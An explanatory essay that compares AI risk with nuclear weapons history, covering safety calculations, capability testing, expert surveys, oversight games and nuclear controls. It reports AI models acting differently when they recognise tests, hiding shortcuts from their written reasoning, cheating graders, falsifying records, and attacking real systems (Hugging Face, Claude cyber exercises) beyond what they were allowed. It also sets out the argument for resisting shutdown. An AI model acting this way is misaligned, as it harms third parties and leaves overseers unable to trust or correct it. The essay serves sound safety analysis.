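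The usual explanation for the mistake is that the designers left lithium-7, part of the bomb's new fuel, out of their model and that it fed the explosion. About 40% of the fuel's lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the rest was lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the safety of particle colliders, repeats this explanation.

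Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that this account is false. When Los Alamos scientists repeated the Bravo calculation with modern computer codes, they found that lithium-7 contributed little to the explosion, and a colleague at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, got similar results. The account was believable because the measured rate at which lithium-7 produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculation misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they doubt that anyone will ever be sure.

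So the designers were wrong by a factor of more than two, and experts then repeated the wrong explanation for decades. The next bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, produced 11 megatons, about three times what its designers predicted, and the one after that fizzled.

LA-602 was a safer kind of calculation because it only had to show that one quantity stayed below another. It could overestimate the danger at each step and still reach a reassuring answer. Bravo's designers had to predict the bomb's actual yield, and pessimistic assumptions could not give them an accurate figure.

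Even a calculation like LA-602 can leave something out. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg use Bravo to argue that anyone assessing a very small risk should also count the chance that the assessment is wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1%. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible flaw.

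### Why AI companies rely on tests

AI has no equivalent of LA-602. Engineers adjust a model's weights until it does well at predicting text and completing tasks, rather than writing its abilities into it directly. Researchers can forecast fairly well how much a model's average error will fall with more compute, but they cannot reliably predict which new skills will come with the improvement. They also cannot determine everything the model will do by examining its weights.

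Martin and Halina described this difference in 2019 in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They wrote that physicists had worked out the principles of the atomic bomb before the Army took over, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence, so a crash programme for AGI would be a much riskier investment. Companies have since built very capable models without finding those principles, which counts against this prediction. But because they lack a theory, they still have to build a model to find out what it can do.

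A company therefore tests each model and publishes the results in a safety report, often called a system card. Many companies also set capability thresholds, abilities that would require stronger precautions. For example, Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could help create new weapons of these kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. Two months later, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in advance.

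The idea is sensible, because the company decides what would count as dangerous before it has a finished product to sell. But a test can show only the minimum a model can do. Users with better tools or methods may get more out of it after release. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate.

Careful tests also take a long time. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory to test whether AI helped 153 novices with biology tasks. They reported in February 2026 that AI had made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. This is much better evidence than a written quiz, but the trial used models from mid-2025, and companies had released newer ones before the results came out.

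### When a model recognises a test

Nitrogen nuclei behave the same way in an accelerator at Oak Ridge as in the air over New Mexico, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test.

This can happen without the model planning it. Training rewards behaviour that graders approve of, and tests often contain clues that somebody is grading, such as a fictional company with an incriminating email in plain view. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 1% of tests. If the company ran thousands more tests of the same kind, it would measure that 1% more precisely but still wouldn't learn that the real rate is 10%.

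Companies have found signs of this in their own models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reported more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. OpenAI also found that it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. These results alone cannot show whether the model behaves better or is better at recognising simulations.

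Testers can read a model's written reasoning for clues, but training can make the reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote about taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

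Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In 2026, some broke into real computer systems after being told they were in a simulation. Companies can make tests more realistic and check the results against records of ordinary use. Those records help reveal common faults, but they come too late for a fault that causes a disaster the first time it appears.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

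Without a theory or fully reliable tests, people rely on expert opinion. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) discussed their estimates with each other.

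| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Will AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment? | 5% |
| Other AI researchers in the same survey | Will failure to control AI cause this? | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | The same question | 0.38% |

The survey's two answers are inconsistent. Failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. A different group of researchers answered each question, and the more specific wording probably made the danger easier to imagine. The estimate is a weak basis for policy because rewording the question doubled it.

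Specialists and superforecasters may disagree partly because people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to study it, and partly because superforecasters have learned that dramatic predictions usually fail. But superforecasters have mostly been tested on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

In a later project, the institute asked sceptics of AI risk and people worried about it to examine each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups were closer on a broader range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous.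 All these estimates are from 2022 and 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since, which should matter most to people whose estimates assumed slow progress.

Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is more than a thousand times Compton's limit. Their figure is a median of opinions rather than a measured risk, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Compton's limit wasn't based on a measurement either.

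### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Tegmark wanted the companies to take responsibility for doing this rigorously. (It gives Compton's figure as one in three million, the same version as Horgan's.)

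Tegmark and his students also tried to show how such a calculation might start. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they had AI models play games in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. They measured the difference in strength with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player 400 points behind can expect to win about 9% of the points. They then modelled a chain of supervision, in which people oversee a trusted model that helps them oversee a stronger one.

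With a gap of 400 points, their best arrangement succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in a game of hidden identities, 10% in a search for malicious computer code and 9.4% in a war game. If real oversight worked like these games, the Compton constant would be between 48% and 91%.

That range depends mostly on which game most resembles the real problem, which nobody knows. The games also assume that the stronger model is trying to defeat its supervisor. If alignment works, the model won't be trying to do that, and the probability of losing control could be far lower. The figures are better understood as a warning that supervision by weaker models may not be enough if alignment fails.

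Tegmark's proposal would still be useful if companies published their reasoning along with the probability, which on its own would be no more useful than Compton's. LA-602 was valuable because other physicists could check its assumptions, and the Oak Ridge team later measured the one that mattered most. A company could publish its reasons for thinking that a model can't or won't escape control, and say which test result would prove it wrong.

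### A finish line nobody agrees on

Martin and Halina also point out that everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after Trinity that they had succeeded, whereas researchers don't agree on how they would recognise AGI. They add that researchers can't even agree on how to test for general intelligence in animals. This comparison still holds. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think AGI has already arrived, while the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

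It is hard to make a decision depend on AGI when people disagree about what counts as AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to confirm it. Groves needed no panel to confirm that the bomb tested in the New Mexico desert had worked. A government that promised to act once AGI arrived could argue about the definition for years while models kept improving.

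People can measure the abilities that make AI dangerous without settling what AGI is, which answers much of Martin and Halina's objection. They grant that success is usually clear for a system with a particular task. Whether a model can design a virus or run an AI research project matters more than what we call it, and a capability threshold can be set for either ability without defining AGI.

Testing for dangerous abilities answers only part of the question, because the tests cover only the abilities that somebody thought of. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater atomic test might ignite the sea. He wrote that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what happens far into new territory. He was wrong about the sea, but his remark is a fair criticism of any list of AI risks. Testing whether a model has an ability also can't establish how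 the model will use it.

### Who accepted the risk?

Compton and Oppenheimer decided to go ahead on behalf of everyone on earth, including their enemies, and wartime secrecy kept the public from objecting. In their defence, they feared a German bomb, and the danger to the atmosphere turned out not to exist. Bethe thought the physics had ruled it out before Trinity.

The danger at Bikini was real, and the people exposed to it had even less to gain. The United States governed the Marshall Islands as a trustee of the United Nations. In April 1954 the islanders asked that the United States stop the tests, or at least take every precaution and compensate them. American officials called the suggestions "eminently reasonable", but tests in the islands continued until 1958. According to the National Security Archive, the islanders harmed by Bravo's fallout received no compensation until the mid-1960s.

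AI companies work much more openly than the bomb's builders did, and people who use their products share in the benefits. But a disaster would also harm people who never use AI, and no company has asked their permission. Some company heads have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. They can reply that AI may cure diseases and that a less careful rival would build it anyway. These are serious reasons, but the people weighing them also expect to profit from AI.

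Kent wants society to agree on limits for catastrophic risk well before an experiment, after a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment. He calculates that to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety policy, an experiment could have at most about a one in a million billion chance per year of destroying humanity, even if we place no value on future generations. Nobody could prove that AI's risk is that low, so a practical limit would have to be much looser and would depend on the size of the benefits. Under the White House Accord, outside auditors are due to start checking the companies' safety work, but the Accord sets no limit on the risk of catastrophe that a company may impose on the public.

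## What changes when the invention can act on its own?

Once physicists were satisfied that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, they had a fairly complete list of what it could do. It would explode where somebody dropped it, or it would fizzle. The makers of an AI agent also have to ask what it might do while carrying out an instruction. This difference is real but not absolute, because nuclear weapons have come close to exploding when nobody ordered it, and AI agents mostly do what somebody asked for.

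### From an order to an explosion

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a nuclear launch as the end of a long process. Its five parts are looking after the weapons, planning, watching for threats, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for commanding nuclear forces. An American weapon goes through roughly these stages:

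1. Somebody has custody of it. In the first years after the war, civilian officials kept the nuclear cores, and the armed forces had to ask for them. The military later took over the weapons, under a rule that nobody may be alone with one.
2. The president, who needs nobody's agreement, sends an order with a code that proves it is genuine. Officers check it against sealed codes of their own, and two of them have to act together to launch a missile.
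3. Many weapons also have a lock that needs a further code. In 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, saw American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe with one young soldier guarding them. President Kennedy ordered locks for such weapons in 1962.
4. A missile or aircraft delivers the warhead. In modern designs, sensors keep it from arming until they register the forces of a real flight.

Each stage either lets the next one happen or prevents it. The weapon cannot choose a different target at any stage, or look for another way to reach the original one.

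People have still come close to losing control of nuclear weapons. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. The break-up triggered several of the steps needed to arm one of them. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster.

A nuclear weapon may have come closest to unauthorised use in October 1962, when American ships were dropping practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine off Cuba. By some accounts the captain, who could not reach Moscow, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack was unlikely to involve only five missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight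 reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warning. No one is known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon, although thieves have taken small amounts of fissile material.

Goldsboro is the hardest of these cases for anyone who says that a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, because that bomb went much of the way towards exploding without an order. But it had no aim. Engineers trying to prevent another accident can replace a weak switch and expect the repair to hold, because the bomb will not look for a way round it.

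### The dead hand

The Soviet Union came closer to building a machine that could start a nuclear attack. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. In the mid-1980s they deployed a system called Perimeter, better known in the West as the dead hand.

According to the usual account, leaders could switch Perimeter on in a crisis. It then monitored its contact with the high command and checked for light, radiation and shocks from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets to broadcast launch orders to missiles across the country. The designers had considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet Union did not adopt it.

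Rendall and colleagues treat the dead hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions. They think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The dead hand shows that a government will let a machine make part of its most important decision. In a crisis that cut communications, a faulty sensor might have led the officers to start a war by mistake.

Yet people had chosen Perimeter's purpose and every condition under which it would act. It could act at the wrong moment, but it had no way to adopt a different purpose. It may have made a mistaken launch less likely in one respect, since leaders who trust that retaliation will happen without them have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning of attack.

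### From an instruction to a result

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find out why a company's website is slow and fix it. The agent's model writes some reasoning and then a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This can go on for thousands of steps until the model writes that the task is done. A company can require a person's approval for certain steps, or use another program to block dangerous ones. But people buy agents so that they don't have to approve most steps.

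Safety is harder to calculate for an AI agent than for a bomb, because an agent that meets an obstacle can try something else. If a bomb has three independent safety devices and each fails in one accident out of 100, all three will fail together in one accident out of a million. (Devices are often less independent than that. At Goldsboro, the bomber's break-up defeated several at once.) If an agent tries 1,000 independent routes around an obstacle, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one will work is about 63%.

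People use the word "autonomy" for three different things:

- *Unsupervised work* means carrying out the steps towards an aim that somebody set, without approval for each step.
- *An unassigned aim* is one that the system pursues although nobody gave it that aim.
- *Resisting correction* means acting to prevent people from stopping or changing the system.

Perimeter worked without supervision once somebody had switched it on, as a guided missile does, and AI companies sell systems that can do the same. An agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it is a more serious problem, but people can still correct it if it lets them. An agent that resists correction is dangerous even if its aim is good, because its makers could no longer fix their mistakes.

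### How training can produce an unassigned aim

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The designers may reward the wrong thing by mistake. Rendall and colleagues also describe a subtler problem, which is that trainers largely don't know why a model does what they reward, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour.

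An agent that earns a reward whenever its program passes a test might learn to write working programs, or to pass tests by any available means. On most tasks nobody could tell the difference. But if the tests for five tasks out of 100 are faulty, so that no correct program can pass them, an agent that only writes working programs will earn 95 rewards, while one that also cheats when necessary can earn 100. Training therefore favours cheating, although everyone involved wanted working programs.

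"Aim" here means a pattern in what the agent does across many situations. As Rendall and colleagues point out, an agent can have an aim without having feelings or consciousness.

Such an agent might resist correction because being switched off would lower its chance of achieving its aim. Suppose it has a 95% chance of success if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that people will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is then 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, and preventing the shutdown would raise it to 95%. The calculation is the same whether the aim is curing a disease or passing a faulty test. Money, computing power and extra copies of itself are similarly useful for most aims.

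Rendall and colleagues compare this to a school of thought in international relations which holds that states seek power whatever else they want. An AI could also do harm without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's example of somebody who builds a dam for green energy and floods an anthill without hating ants.

The calculation leaves out the chance that resistance will fail and lead people to shut the agent down sooner. It also assumes that the agent doesn't aim to accept correction, though companies try to instil that aim. And an agent that needs to run for only a few more minutes has little to gain from making itself hard to switch off. So the argument gives a reason to expect some pressure towards resistance, but it doesn't establish how strong that pressure is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought it difficult to justify near-certainty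 on either side, whether that power-seeking by misaligned AI gravely threatens humanity or that it is no threat at all.

### Copies and successors

Unlike a bomb, a model can be stolen by copying it. The thief can then run as many copies as they have computers for, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice the theft. A capable enough agent might also copy itself. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) compares uncontained AGI to an invasive species such as the cane toad, which multiplies once it reaches a place without defences. The essay adds that built-in safeguards would not last once a model was freely available. Removing them from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees.

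The comparison with toads is imperfect because a large model needs a lot of expensive hardware to run. A stolen copy of the weights does nothing until a person or an AI agent finds computers to run it on. This slows the spread of copies but doesn't rule it out, because anyone with money can rent computers.

An AI can also help build its successor. An atomic bomb sets off the hydrogen bomb, but Edward Teller's colleagues had to design it. AI models already do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible loop of recursive self-improvement that includes chips and chip factories as well as software. They quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade if companies keep scaling AI up and nobody agrees to slow down.

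Bottlenecks could make the loop much slower. If AI did 90% of the research work instantly, but the remaining 10% took people as long as before, research would be only ten times faster, though that would still be an enormous change. Experiments also need computing power, and factories take time to build. If people failed to notice that a model had an aim nobody gave it, the model might pass that aim to its successor, whether or not doing so was one of its aims.

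### Seven hundred agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The attack led to California's lawsuit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the main attack.

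OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone and attack a practice target using only one specified weakness. The makers of the exercises estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked that way, so an agent that followed the rules could have solved at most 70%. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them set up a message board, and within days about 1,200 agents were using it. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

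Within hours they could produce the right answer to any exercise. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found the answer, so they looked for a way to deceive it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up a check on how answers were found.

The agents were working unsupervised, as OpenAI intended, but they were also pursuing an aim nobody had assigned them, which was to get a passing score by means their instructions ruled out. They seem to have recognised this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but METR found that such hesitation very rarely changed what agents did.

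Many of the agents also worked to help the others, though nobody had told them to in this exercise. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which may explain why.

The evidence on whether AI agents resist correction is mixed. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, and a person trying to correct these agents would have relied on those records. But the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

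Several agents agreed to end their runs early, even though they would probably fail their tasks as a result, so that others could learn something about the scorer. This does not suggest a survival instinct, but it is consistent with the argument about useful steps, because an agent that shares an aim with a thousand others can end its own run without giving up the aim. People who wanted to stop such a group would have to stop every agent in it.

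METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, while the rest used a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Their investigation also stopped at 13 July, and OpenAI says that agents compromised its own systems after that date.

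### Claude outside the simulation

Anthropic then searched its own records. It first described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. In each, Claude was attempting a hacking exercise that an outside partner had built. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment of how the four models had behaved:

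- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model broke into outside systems, then realised that they were real and stopped.
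- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon the task and could not.

In July Anthropic explained the first three cases mainly as operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks Claude interpreted the evidence in whatever way let the task continue, and was reckless about possible harm. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

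In these cases, agents did dangerous work without supervision. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide anything. Mythos 5 did look for money at one point, because it needed a phone number to register an account. This is a small example of how an ordinary task can make resources useful to an agent that has no wish for wealth.

| | OpenAI's agents | Claude |
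|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised work | Yes | Yes |
| An unassigned aim | Yes, to pass by cheating | Not found, though it used means that nobody had approved |
| Resisting correction | Partly, by falsifying records to fool a scorer | Not found |

Anthropic was judging its own product here, and it has also asked METR to investigate. One of Anthropic's findings makes the last entry in the table less reassuring. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, it treated everything as simulated. A supervisor who relied on the monitor would have been misled, even though Claude had not set out to deceive anyone.

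### Were these only badly run tests?

Sceptics can reply that people made the important mistakes. They gave agents impossible exercises, failed to isolate them, and told them to hack. Both companies had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that their public products use. METR thinks those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the OpenAI agents' actions, and Anthropic says one set would have blocked its three main cases. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything.

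These are good reasons not to expect an office assistant to break into a company soon. But the faulty connection explains only how the agents could reach real systems, not why they attacked them, which is the question for alignment. It also doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions there.

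The objection that people set the goal is stronger for Claude than for OpenAI's agents. Claude's instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when reruns included hints that it had no permission. To impress a grader, OpenAI's agents broke clear instructions and wrote that they were doing so.

Newer models seem to behave better, but the evidence is hard to read. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. The result therefore doesn't say what they would do on the real internet. (Models that recognise tests cause this problem more generally.)

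None of the evidence from 2026 shows an AI system trying to prevent its own shutdown. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and the attack ended. The prediction that future systems will resist correction relies on the argument from useful steps. It also assumes that agents will become more capable and that they will pursue their aims over longer periods. Both assumptions are plausible, but these incidents don't prove the prediction.

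### Fearon's objection

In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence when, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. He calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition.

Fearon compares the resulting debates to Calvinball, a game from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go along. If somebody worries that AGI could take over a country's nuclear command system, Fearon answers that the country should disconnect the system from outside networks. The other person can then reply that AGI might brainwash the people who run the system, and Fearon admits that he isn't sure what anyone could do about that. If we may imagine any power that physics allows, he says,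 the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build AGI would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

Fearon prefers to begin with what a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics or predict where a general would attack if he decided by tossing a coin in private. It also could not predict whether the United States and China would be at war in a given year, because too many small events affect the outcome. And if it invented a new weapon, thousands of people would still have to agree on how to build and use it. He concludes that AGI is unlikely to let one country disarm another nuclear power, since an attacker would need an enormous number of untested steps to go right.

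Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, but biological warfare is now a real danger. This is correct, but it gives no reason to expect any particular danger, and Fearon is right that a policy has to deal with particular dangers.

A better reply is that loss of control can begin well below superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only ordinary hacking skills, a great deal of persistence and a way to share their work. Fearon's limits don't rule this out, and he says he has no considered view on AI with its own agency. His strongest limit is that plans need people's cooperation, but this protects people less if they have already handed much of the work to AI.

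### Giving control away

People could also lose control of AI by choosing to rely on it. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported, under the headline *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

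Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Anthropic, Wang's company and Altman's company all sell agents that make decisions for people, so Wang and Altman stood to gain by making this look like Anthropic's problem.

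Amodei's distinction is sensible, and refusing to let AI make any important decision would also do harm. If an AI diagnoses an illness more reliably than doctors do, patients will suffer when a hospital ignores it. But governing consists largely of tasks, and officials could let AI assess benefit claims one year and draft regulations the next, with good reasons each time. AI might end up doing most of the governing without anyone having voted for that. A useful test is whether people could reverse the handover. A city can take its traffic lights back from an AI in an afternoon, but it would have much more trouble replacing an AI that had run its tax office for ten years, after the staff who understood the work had left.

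Leaders seem less likely to give up the decision to launch nuclear weapons than any other. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government will delegate it to a machine. American law calls for a human in the loop, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should keep the decision, and China's rules reserve it for one man. The essay also argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important choice of their lives. Militaries also have less need for AI in nuclear launches because they choose most targets in advance.

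The dead hand is a partial exception, since Soviet leaders prepared to delegate the decision in case they were dead. A leader who keeps the decision may still depend on AI for the facts. Shanahan finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considers its use in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence and surveillance, almost certain. An error there could reach a president through several reports whose writers didn't know AI had shaped them. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, especially under stress. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that new manoeuvring missiles could cut the time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

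In 1983 Petrov could doubt the computer because he knew what a real attack should look like and the warning didn't fit. An officer whose radar, satellite analysis and intelligence summary all came from AI systems might find that they all agreed. Shanahan wants advisers to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. The officer would then know which reports to doubt, but he would still need another source to check them against and a few minutes to do it.

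## Which restraints on nuclear weapons could work on AGI?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki. Officers like Stanislav Petrov deserve some of the credit, but governments also guarded the materials and secrets behind the bomb, agreed to inspections, and threatened to answer one nuclear attack with another. Each of these restraints depended on features of the bomb that AGI may not share.

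### Guarding the material and the secrets

Leslie Groves hoped to keep the bomb from other countries by secretly buying up uranium ore around the world. He thought the Soviet Union had so little good ore that it might need 20 years to build a bomb. But uranium is fairly common, and Soviet teams found enough in Germany, Eastern Europe and their own country.

Fissile material is easier to control than ore, because making it takes a large and unusual plant. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA assumes a bomb needs only 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a fraction of that would be enough.

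The bomb's design leaked long before the Soviet Union could build one. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before Hiroshima. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was a close copy. But Fuchs could not supply the plutonium, and the first Soviet production reactor started up only in 1948. The historian David Holloway thinks spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The American monopoly lasted four years mainly because the Soviet Union needed time to build the factories.

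A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need factories to build the model. Theft is often unnecessary, because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading ones. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available. Companies in 1945 had no such reason to publish the design of a bomb.

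A government could try to stop model weights from leaving the country. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights while tightening the rules on chips. Because border guards can find a crate of chips but not a file, this is a sensible choice if only one of the two controls can be enforced.

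### How far chips resemble uranium

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a project need? | Kilograms for a bomb | Many thousands of chips to train a frontier model | One copy |
| Who makes it? | Operators of enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants | Mostly one company, TSMC of Taiwan, with machines from one Dutch company, ASML | Companies with enough chips |
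| Can outsiders detect it? | Often, from its radiation | Not a single chip, but a large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat | Hardly |
| Can its owner copy it? | No | No | Yes, almost for free |
| How long does it stay useful? | Thousands of years for plutonium, longer for uranium | A few years at the frontier | Until a better model replaces it |

Horowitz and Kahn argue that, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce, concentrated raw materials, AI has no input that governments can reliably keep from others. They accept that chips come closest, but note reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and expect Chinese companies to learn to make good chips themselves.

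Groves's experience suggests this contrast is too sharp. The raw material was never very scarce, and the control worked because few countries could process it. Silicon is also common, but hardly anyone can turn it into an advanced chip. Smuggling chips is also less dangerous than smuggling plutonium, because 8 kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, while 8 kilograms of chips would be far too few to train a frontier model.

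Chips are also a weaker bottleneck than plutonium because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 550 of the same chips in five years. Weapon designers also learned to use less plutonium, but nobody has made a bomb with a two-hundredth of the plutonium used in the Trinity test.

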